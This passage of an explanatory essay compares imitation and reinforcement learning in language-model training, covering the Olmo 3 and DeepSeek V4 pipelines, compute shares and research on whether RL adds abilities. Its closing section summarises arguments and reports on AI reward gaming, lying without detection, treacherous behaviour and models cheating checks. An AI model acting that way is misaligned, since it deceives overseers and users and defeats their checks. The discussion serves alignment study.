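| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers from other models | DPO | One pass | About 50 per run |
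| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | Policy gradient | 2,300 updates | 4,700 for the last 1,550 updates |

Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the tokens in the first three stages. Every pretraining update only trains the model to imitate text, but the next-token loss doesn't determine which text to imitate, so the developers chose it by optimising benchmark scores. They trained many models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures of sources and topics, and measured how well each one predicted benchmark answers. They fitted formulas to the results to predict the scores for any mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted average. They also repeated the best web pages up to seven times.

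The developers continued this search in midtraining. For each candidate dataset, they typically trained briefly on an equal mixture of that dataset and web text, then compared the model with one trained on web text alone. They also judged whole mixtures by how well the model performed after a round of SFT. A mixture without question-and-answer or instruction data did better on mathematics and code but worse on general questions, so they chose a final mixture that compromised between the two.

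About 58% of the midtraining tokens are labelled "synthetic", mostly because a language model wrote or rewrote them. By subject, 20% of the tokens are code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions with answers, 8% reasoning traces and 6% instructions with responses. The remaining third is web pages and PDFs, which keep the mixture from moving too far from the pretraining text. The base model has therefore already trained on the formats used in SFT before SFT begins.

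Midtraining can also resume training exactly where pretraining stopped. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the later stages of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the previous generation. The study's midtraining run loads the model's parameters and the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each step using a running record of recent gradients.

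For SFT, the developers collected prompts and had two reasoning models from other companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, write most of the answers. About 42% of the examples are mathematics and science, and 30% are coding. For one large set of coding problems, they used rejection sampling: they sampled up to 16 answers per problem from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. They also removed answers in which the model identified itself as another developer's product, so that Olmo would not learn to do the same.

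When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, performance fell. But the same traces were useful as the preferred answers in DPO pairs. The rejected answers came from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model in the same series, to make the difference in quality large and consistent. Instead of having people compare the answers, the researchers assumed that the larger model usually answers better, and DPO trained their model on that difference. Reinforcement learning also brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

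The final stage divides its prompts among mathematics (29%), instructions with checkable requirements (29%), coding (22%) and general chat (20%). The first three have verifiable rewards. A program compares mathematical answers with a key, functions check whether an answer follows the instructions, and test cases score the code. For chat, Qwen3 32B grades each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison.

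Olmo 3 uses a modified version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. It also drops the KL penalty, which the rerun of OLMo 2 in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* still used with a coefficient of 0.01. The Olmo 3 developers found that removing the penalty caused neither instability nor over-optimisation of the reward. After the first release, at 750 updates, they continued the run to 2,300. Scores were still improving when they stopped because they had run out of computing capacity.

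### DeepSeek V4 ends with distillation

DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, six times as many as were used for Olmo 3 32B. The loss has an extra term for predicting the token after the next one. Its weight was 0.3 for most of pretraining and 0.1 towards the end. Midtraining added agentic data, meaning records of models working through tasks with tools.

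After that, Olmo's developers train one model on all subjects through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks or following instructions. Each specialist starts from the base model and goes through SFT and then GRPO with rewards suited to its area. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, using different penalties for long answers.

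For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek uses the model being trained as the judge, in place of the kind of reward model InstructGPT used, which outputs a single number. The model reasons about an answer using a written list of criteria and then scores it, and reinforcement learning improves both its answering and its judging. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this needs only a small set of human annotations. The method also makes the reward less independent of the policy, since a mistaken belief could affect both the answer and the grade.

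The final model learns from more than ten specialists by on-policy distillation, writing its own answers while the teachers supply probabilities for each token. In DeepSeek's previous version, V3.2, a joint reinforcement learning stage across several areas had done this job. The new loss is

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ its weight. Taken literally, the formula asks the student to satisfy every teacher on every prompt. Suppose there are two possible next tokens in a mathematical solution, and the mathematics specialist gives the right one 90% while the coding specialist gives it 30%. With equal weights, the best student gives it 66%, so the weaker teacher would hold it back. DeepSeek intends the student to follow whichever specialist fits the task. Its software also sorts the training examples by teacher, which suggests that each example has only one.

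DeepSeek computes the KL divergence over the entire vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Using only the token that the student wrote takes less computation but gives a noisy estimate. For example, if the student divides its probability equally between two tokens and the teacher assigns them 90% and 10%, the exact divergence is 0.51, but a single-token estimate would be either −0.59 or 1.61. DeepSeek found that such noise often made training unstable. Storing full probabilities from more than ten teachers would take too much memory, so the software stores each teacher's last internal vectors and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

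Training on the model's own text also creates problems that don't arise with a fixed corpus. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt a job at any time, and restarting unfinished answers would favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. The model would then learn to write shorter answers for reasons unrelated to reward. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model writes it and resumes interrupted answers from the last saved token.

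Olmo's last stage optimises reward, while V4's last stage trains a student model to match teachers. In each area, the student learns from a specialist trained with reward, and can at best equal that specialist. The advantage is that a single model covers all the areas. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that distillation largely avoids the losses that often come from merging parameters or from joint reinforcement learning. Experiments by Ren and colleagues fit the claim about merging.

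Other developers can now set up similar training with standard tools. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several software packages that support it, including one with ready-made examples for multiple teachers. In another package, SWIFT, developers can choose where the training answers come from and set a separate number to select forward KL, reverse KL or a compromise between them. The usual account uses both features to distinguish imitation from reward optimisation.

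Some research methods use both objectives within a single training stage. Jiang and colleagues describe one that gives the model the opening of an expert solution, applies the SFT loss to that opening and uses reinforcement learning on the model's continuation. Another switches to expert examples when the model's own attempts go badly and back to reinforcement learning when they improve. Jiang and colleagues also surveyed application papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that a growing share combined SFT with reinforcement learning.

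### Text that passes from model to model

Companies distil their own specialist models into one, but reasoning traces also pass between companies. QwQ-32B and R1 learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3 imitated their traces during SFT. Some of its midtraining traces came from o4-mini, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 had therefore imitated the results of at least three other reinforcement learning runs before it began its own. If we follow Byrnes and trace a skill back to its origin, part of Olmo 3's midtraining and most of its SFT would count as reinforcement learning.

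Olmo's training also depends heavily on one company's models. Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote mathematical web pages for midtraining, wrote many of the SFT answers, supplied both sides of the DPO pairs and graded chat answers during reinforcement learning. An error or habit that these models share could enter Olmo at any of these four stages, and a Qwen judge might not penalise it.

Licences influence which models developers use to generate training text. Two existing collections of rewritten mathematical text had performed well in tests, but they were made with Meta's Llama models, whose licence restricts the use of their output, so Ettinger and colleagues produced their own versions with Qwen3. Jiang and colleagues observe a similar shift in research papers from data bought through commercial services towards data generated with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

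Model-written text can also reach a corpus by accident, as it did with DeepSeek-V3-Base. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out web pages that looked mass-produced by software. This was meant to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models produce worse and less varied text. Such a filter can catch repetitive templates, but it may miss a careful chatbot answer that someone copied to a forum, because it looks much like any other post.

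DeepSeek's filtering is consistent with Olmo's use of synthetic text. Much of the synthetic text in Olmo's midtraining had a purpose and some form of quality control, such as a program that checked the answer or a trial run that measured the text's effect, whereas mass-produced web pages are not selected in this way.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Developers have published only a few figures, and the figures measure different things.

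| Model | Date of figure | Quantity compared with pretraining | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 2022 | Arithmetic operations in the PPO stage | 1.6% |
| R1 and R1-Zero together | September 2025 | GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and SFT data | About 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Cost of all post-training | Over 10% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | December 2025 | GPU-days for reinforcement learning | 11% to 23% |

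The first three rows use the developers' own numbers. The Olmo range is an estimate based on running times. The extended run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with 43,300 for pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension. The first 750 updates took about five more days on an unstated number of GPUs. The low end of the range excludes these updates, and the high end assumes they used the entire cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

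The shares rise with time, but four models whose computing was counted differently can't establish a trend. GPU time probably overstates reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because generating text one token at a time uses the processors less efficiently than ordinary training. Trial runs also complicate the totals. Ettinger and colleagues had to run each post-training stage several times to find good settings, and evaluation took 10% to 20% of their computing budget while they developed the recipe on a smaller model.

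Distillation also hides some of the reinforcement learning that a model depends on. Olmo learned from the answers of QwQ-32B and R1, but its total doesn't include the reinforcement learning that produced those models. A company that distils could therefore report a small share for reinforcement learning while relying on a great deal of it. V4 raises a similar problem within one company, because a full account would have to add up the runs of all its specialists.

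Theory doesn't determine what the share should be. Song and colleagues note that researchers have studied how performance scales with compute in each training stage separately, so they know much less about how decisions across all stages affect the final model.

The leading closed developers don't publish how they split training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for their current models. xAI came closest in July 2025, when it said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, but it gave no figures that would let others check the claim. Numbers such as 20% or 50% in forum discussions are guesses.

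Even informed estimates of training costs can be far from correct. In January 2025 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1 had cost about $1 million, or 18% of the $5.6 million DeepSeek had reported for training V3. In September DeepSeek put the cost of R1 and R1-Zero together at $294,000, about 5% of the V3 figure.

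## How much of a model's ability comes from each objective

The share of compute that developers use for each objective may differ a great deal from how much that objective contributes to the finished model. In July 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that language models still get most of their knowledge and skills from imitation, during pretraining and SFT, and that RLVR then makes comparatively small adjustments. He accepts that RLVR matters in practice, since companies wouldn't pay for it otherwise. Researchers have tested parts of his claim by giving base models many attempts, by changing how those models sample, and by letting a trained model choose a few of the base model's tokens.

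### Information per token

Byrnes's main theoretical argument compares how much information a model gets from each objective for the same computation. Toby Ord did the calculation in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits of new information per token for most of pretraining.

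A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per answer, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits on average. If an answer takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before anyone scores the result, the ratio is about 3 million. Byrnes concludes that RLVR might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of all training compute.

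These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord points out that graded rewards could carry more than one bit, and that much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little. Byrnes also suggested that RLVR would account for about 0.01% of the changes to the weights, but that doesn't follow from these figures. One bit of reward determines only whether an update happens and in which direction. Rewarding an answer raises the probability of every token in it, so the update can be as large as the one from imitating a text of the same length.

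Byrnes adds two kinds of indirect evidence. First, models still reason in text that people can mostly read, although RLVR usually rewards only the final answer. If reward had thoroughly reshaped the reasoning, he would expect it to drift towards apparently random tokens. Critics reply that a model can learn new ways of choosing its next step and still write each step in ordinary English. Second, companies still buy text for models to imitate, such as experts' written reasoning. Byrnes couldn't separate this spending from what they pay for reinforcement learning tasks, so it shows only that imitation data still has a market.

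### Bits of selection

To make "most" precise, Byrnes counts how far each stage raises the probability of success, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a random policy completes some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a base model completes it 0.1% of the time, and RLVR raises that to 90%. Then

imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

RLVR: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

By this count, 97% of the ability came from imitation. Byrnes made up the numbers, but similar ones hold for any task that a base model can occasionally do. A random policy with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of writing a particular 20-token answer.

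The measure depends heavily on the length of the answer. If the task requires 200 particular tokens, the random policy's probability falls to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and imitation's share rises to 99.7%, although RLVR's contribution is unchanged. Most of the 322 bits reflect spelling, grammar and staying on the subject, which every stage after pretraining depends on.

Counting bits also understates the value of reliability. Raising success from 90% to 99.9% adds only 0.15 bits but cuts the number of failures by a factor of 100, which may decide whether a company can leave a program running unattended. Byrnes agrees that the step from 0.1% to 90% matters enormously to users. The count is about where a behaviour came from, and it would be a poor guide to what a developer should pay for next.

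### Why a few bits can change so much

Critics of Byrnes's argument ask why companies would spend so much on reinforcement learning if it adds so little to a model's ability. Part of the answer is that companies base spending on what the next unit of compute will add, while Byrnes is describing each method's total contribution. If a model's loss falls with compute to the power of −0.05, multiplying a large pretraining run by ten removes only about 11% of the remaining reducible loss. Reinforcement learning can then be the better use of money, even if nearly all of the model's ability came from pretraining. Byrnes replies that whenever they can, companies do instead distil a model that already reasons well, which is cheaper. A company at the frontier can't do this because it has no stronger model to copy.

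Bits also differ in importance. A fact about one town's bakery and a habit of checking each step may take equally few bits to store, but the habit affects every long answer the model writes. Beren Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning can improve a model noticeably in as few as ten updates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it learns inefficiently. He argues that pretraining provides many bits about a loss that nobody cares about for its own sake, while each reward is about the task itself, so most of the pretraining gradient is noise for that task.

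Millidge uses the same idea to explain his observation that self-training, or SFT on a model's own successful answers, works less well than policy gradients. He argues that the signal about success gets lost among gradients for predicting incidental tokens. This argument is much weaker here than in the comparison with pretraining on other people's text, because REINFORCE's first update can be identical to SFT on the same answers, incidental tokens included.

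Millidge agrees with Byrnes that reward alone could not teach a model a language, because that takes far more bits of information than rewards can supply. In his account, midtraining brings the model close enough to the target behaviour for some attempts to succeed, and reinforcement learning then moves the parameters a short distance in a very precise direction. He adds that a small change to a large model's parameters can change its behaviour a lot. For example, a model choosing between continuing and checking its work might check 10% of the time. Raising the difference between the two logits by about 5 in favour of checking increases that rate to 95%. If the same internal change affects every such choice, the model will write very different answers, although it has gained little knowledge.

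### Giving the base model more attempts

If RLVR mainly makes existing abilities reliable, a base model should catch up with its RLVR-trained version once it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using mathematics, coding and visual reasoning problems. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model before and after RLVR, and compared pass@k. The models included Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and a few others.

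The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The table follows a single GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. Its figures are percentages for problems outside the training set.

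| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 updates | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 updates | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 updates | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-answer accuracy kept rising while coverage fell, but the early losses in coverage are small, and some comparisons go the other way. Yue and colleagues also trained the model with six different algorithms, and on MATH500 all six versions ended slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. Their claim that base models consistently overtake trained ones is therefore too strong for short runs, because the drop in coverage becomes clear only as training continues.

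Results on individual problems are similar. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The curves also crossed in coding, where lucky guesses are nearly impossible because a program has to pass a set of tests.

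Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths. They measured the trained model's answers by their perplexity under the base model, the usual measure of surprise per token, and found it typical of the base model's own more likely outputs. The test covered only two problems, and because perplexity averages over tokens, it can be low even when the whole answer is very improbable. Suppose the base model gives 96% of the tokens in an answer a probability of 1 and each of the others a probability of 10%. The perplexity is then 1.10, barely above the minimum of 1. Yet if the answer has 6,000 tokens, the other 240 tokens together have a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰. The probability of solving the problem could be higher, since other wordings may also be correct, but a low perplexity doesn't establish that the base model would ever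 produce such a path.

The loss of coverage may also come from the choice of reward objective. A model might solve one problem half the time and another once in 100 attempts. Ordinary expected reward improves if the first rate rises to 90% and the second falls to zero, even though the model had a 92% chance of solving the second problem within 256 attempts. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives rare successes more weight. In the best case, models trained with it needed about a twentieth as many samples as GRPO-trained models to reach the same coverage.

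By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, meaning it was trained on R1's answers, scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that imitation can add reasoning patterns that RLVR can't. But R1 had developed its reasoning partly through reward, so the experiment doesn't show which objective first produced those patterns.

### Sampling that favours likely answers

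Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for a way to get good single answers from a base model with no checker and no training. If RLVR merely sharpens the base model's distribution, they reasoned, one could sharpen it directly by sampling each answer y with probability proportional to

p(y | x)^α

with α above 1. At α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

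Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's choices less random, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model can give one answer starting with A, with a probability of 40%, and three starting with B, with a probability of 20% each. Lowering the temperature to the equivalent of α = 4 makes the model start with A only 16% of the time, because B is the more probable first token, at 60%. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers makes it start with A 84% of the time, because the most probable complete answer starts with A. The power distribution therefore takes into account that a probable next token can lead to a poor solution.

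Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because that would require adding up all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a statistical method from 1953. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen position. The algorithm divides the new version's probability by the old version's, with both raised to the power α, and corrects the ratio for how readily the model proposes each version. If the ratio is above 1, the algorithm keeps the new version. Otherwise, it keeps the new version with a probability equal to the ratio. After several rewrites, the model adds another block.

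With three small models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du report that this method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, which has the kind of problem used in the GRPO training, and beat it on coding and general instructions, without reducing variety. The method needs more computation each time the model is used. With 16 blocks and 10 rewrites per block, the model writes more than 40 times as many tokens as it returns. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by extending many candidate answers in parallel. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead concentrates the rewriting on the few places where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain.

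Power sampling has since proved less effective on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on newer models. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. On recent AIME problems, it gave neither Qwen model a consistent gain over ordinary sampling. With Qwen3 4B, more responses ended in repetition (13.1%, up from 6.7%) or without a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%).

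The difference between easy and hard problems fits the idea that sharpening finds typical answers. Favouring probable answers helps when a model's correct solutions are more probable than its mistakes. When the model usually fails, its most probable answer may well be wrong. Sharpening can also favour repetitive text, which is highly predictable. Unlike the model's own probabilities, a reward can pick out an improbable answer because it is correct.

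### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues then asked which of the trained model's token choices produce its higher accuracy. Their hybrid runs the base model and the GRPO-trained model side by side. It samples from the base model when both rank the same token first, and otherwise takes the trained model's top-ranked token. The table gives results for Qwen3 4B on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem.

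| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed points | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain while taking only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model. Starting the answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of it on its own. Inserting words such as "Wait", which trained models often write before checking a step, made the base model worse when they were placed by a fixed rule.

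The result partly supports Byrnes, since the base model wrote 96% of the text. But the paper's subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", understates how much the trained model contributed. The 38 correct answers that the researchers examined contained 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, or about 240 per answer. Three quarters of them were ordinary changes of wording. The hybrid also has to run the trained model at every step to find the disagreements, so the result doesn't show that a short list of corrections would work as well.

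The base model overtook the trained one in larger samples, as Yue and colleagues had found. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6%, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.3%, 66.8% and 72.5%. The trained model had evidently learned useful choices, but its narrow range of answers kept it from making full use of them. These newer models are still far smaller than leading ones, and nobody has published the same comparison for a frontier model.

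### Problems the base model never solves

The strongest published evidence against Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. They conclude that reinforcement learning can discover solution paths that the starting model lacks entirely.

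Byrnes doubts that the paper proves this. Its charts stop at 256 attempts, and a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries would fail all 256 attempts 97% of the time. He also suspects that many of these problems need long chains of steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 10⁻²⁰, too rarely to see in any practical number of attempts. If RLVR raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

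Whether that is a new ability depends on how ability is defined. The base model could take every step, so Byrnes calls it an old ability made reliable. But the base model could not solve the whole problem in practice, so a user would see the task go from impossible to routine. Measuring coverage at large k doesn't settle the question, because coverage depends so sharply on the reliability of each step. On a 20-step problem, a base model that gets each step right 70% of the time has a 56% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, while one that gets each step right 60% of the time has about a 4% chance. Only the first would usually appear to have had the ability all along, even though both have the same kind of skill.

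A model that never solves the long problem in this example earns no reward from it, but reinforcement learning can start with shorter problems. If the model gets each step right 10% of the time, it solves a two-step problem about once in 100 attempts, which is enough to learn from. As it gets better at each step, it can start learning from three- and four-step problems. The base model's success rate on the long problem therefore doesn't limit what the model can learn from a well-chosen sequence of tasks.

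In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested a version of this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, controlling which strategies it had seen. They invented an arithmetic with 11 scrambled symbols in place of numbers, so that the model's existing skill in mathematics would help less. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting value, which suits working backwards. The researchers used SFT to teach one copy of the model to work forwards, another to work backwards and a third to do either at random, all on problems with two to five steps. They then applied GRPO. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine steps, half of each kind.

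| Training | Forwards only | Backwards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on 2–5 steps | 48.0% | 18.4% | 60.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on 6–9 steps | 58.3% | 50.8% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 updates which one to use for each kind of problem. The other two models never discovered the strategy they lacked, and stayed at about 11% on the kind of problem that didn't suit the one they knew. Zhang and colleagues cite a related finding by Venhoff and colleagues, that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours their base models already have.

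Besides the selection effect, the model that worked backwards improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suit that strategy. If the steps are independent and there are 7.5 on average, this corresponds to raising the reliability of each step from about 88% to 99.5%. As in Byrnes's example, a modest improvement in each step made a large difference overall. The gain required practice on longer problems than SFT had covered; more training on short ones made this model slightly worse.

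The researchers also chained several problems together, so that each answer became an input to the next. When SFT had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples, reinforcement learning made no progress, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with experiments by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. Krishnamurthy's group trained for at most 1,000 updates, with a KL penalty and on one narrow task, so the model might have learned to chain problems with longer training or a more gradual sequence of problems. The conflict matters to the debate because a model that can learn to combine its skills without examples could end up behaving very differently from anything it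 imitated.

### Discovery

Richard Sutton thinks generative AI can't make real discoveries, meaning knowledge that nobody had before, because it can't evaluate its own outputs. The standard example of such a discovery comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played move 37, which its model of human play had given a probability of about one in 10,000.

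Choosing that move took only about 13 bits of selection. Sampling from the human model 10,000 times would probably have produced it too, but nothing in that model marked it as better than the other unlikely moves. AlphaGo identified it as a good move by searching through possible continuations and estimating who would win. The strongest form of Sutton's point is therefore that an imitator can produce a discovery but need something other than imitation to recognise it.

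AlphaGo Zero, a successor that used no human games, started from random play in 2017. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, and AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Byrnes uses these programs as examples of building knowledge through reward, since they reconstructed and surpassed what players had worked out over centuries. He argues that RLVR does nothing on that scale, because a language model absorbs human knowledge by imitation and reward then adjusts it slightly.

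AlphaZero's own training complicates the contrast. At each position, the program searches ahead and records the share of the search, s(a), that went to each move a. The network then learns by minimising

−Σ s(a) log π(a) + (z − v)²

where v is its prediction of the result and z is the actual result of the game. The first term is the imitative loss, with the program's own search as the expert. It gives the network a whole distribution to match at every move, far more than one bit per game. Reward enters through z, which teaches the network to judge positions and so makes the next search better. AlphaZero discovers things by searching and checking, and it stores them by imitation. What it never does is imitate people.

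Go also suits this approach unusually well. The program can simulate the game perfectly, every game has a clear winner, and millions of games can run in parallel. Playing an opponent of equal strength keeps the difficulty right throughout training. Yue and colleagues add that a language model has far more possible actions than a Go program, so it needs human text to get started. Starting from that text also limits the model, because most answers that depart far from it are nonsense and earn no reward.

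In 2026 language models produced results on open mathematical problems, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. The first is about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the second is about when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map. Experts can check a proof or a counterexample without knowing how the model that wrote it was trained, so a correct new result is good evidence that these models can do more than repeat what people have already written.

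Byrnes accepts that such results are new but thinks they are a small step from existing knowledge. He argues that mathematicians could follow the unit-distance argument fairly quickly using concepts they already had, whereas a student needs years to get from school mathematics to advanced number theory. His critics answer that human discoveries also tend to rearrange familiar ideas around one small insight. Ease of understanding is a poor measure of how hard a result was to find, since a short counterexample that can be checked in minutes may take decades to find.

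The results are much weaker evidence about which objective produced the ability. The developers haven't published the mixture of text and rewarded problems used to train these systems, so outsiders can't tell whether a key idea came from a little-known paper in the corpus, from practice on similar problems or from a very large number of attempts. If a base model would find a proof once in a million tries, a company with a reliable proof checker could find it by sampling alone. Mathematicians could trace the individual steps if the reasoning were published, but as far as Byrnes could tell, the reasoning behind the Jacobian result had not been released. To separate the contributions, researchers would need to run the kind of comparison that Yue and colleagues ran, testing the model before and after reinforcement learning with the same problem, checker and number of attempts.

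## What each objective does to a model's behaviour

How a model gained its abilities may also affect how it uses them. Some AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, expect the two objectives to fail in different ways. Imitation would reproduce the range of human conduct, including its faults, while reward optimisation would produce whatever scores highest, whether or not anyone would approve of it. If they are right, the growing share of reinforcement learning in training is a safety problem.

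### Byrnes on ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that random actions almost never achieve anything difficult. If an AI system founds a successful company or invents a scientific theory, something must therefore explain how it found the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may search for actions that bring about an outcome, which he calls consequentialism, or it may predict what a skilled person would do and do that.

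Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms look for actions that maximise an objective by any available means. According to Byrnes, this makes harmless-sounding aims dangerous. Rewarding a system when a person is happy also rewards it for drugging that person. If an objective penalises lying, the penalty can apply only to lies that someone detects, so the system can avoid it by lying without getting caught. Small-scale examples are common in games, such as a program Byrnes mentions in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

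Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, whereas watching other people does not directly change what a person does. In Byrnes's example, an onlooker who sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. An agent trained purely on reward would treat Ahmed as a source of information for its own purposes. A pretrained model continues a text as people would, and kindness in human writing is rarely part of a scheme.

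Byrnes combines these points in a diagram with three kinds of behaviour: kindness that stays kind, kindness that lasts only until betrayal is advantageous, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent replies. Suppose they make up 57%, 3% and 40% of a base model's behaviour. RLHF removes most of the third kind, but it doesn't separate the first two, because raters can't tell them apart. If the third kind disappears, the shares of the first two become 95% and 5%. RLVR then selects for success. If the second kind passes the check 60% of the time and the first kind 50%, each round of filtering and imitation multiplies the ratio of the second kind to the first by 1.2. After 17 rounds, the second kind makes up more than half of the model's behaviour.

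These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the check. If better tests caught the cheating and cut its pass rate to 40%, the same process would reduce the share of treacherous behaviour. Byrnes accepts that developers can improve what he calls the exchange rate between competence and niceness. He doubts they can eliminate the trade-off, since a system could pursue almost any goal better with more resources and fewer people able to interfere. His diagram rests partly on this general argument and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He doesn't think current models are mostly hiding treacherous plans.

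Byrnes's estimate that nearly all of a model's ability comes from imitation gives only limited reassurance about its goals. Critics think even a small amount of reinforcement learning could change those goals a great deal. Byrnes agrees that he can't calculate from first principles how quickly reinforcement learning weakens what a model learned by imitation. He considers it a bad sign that comparatively little reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) already causes visible problems.

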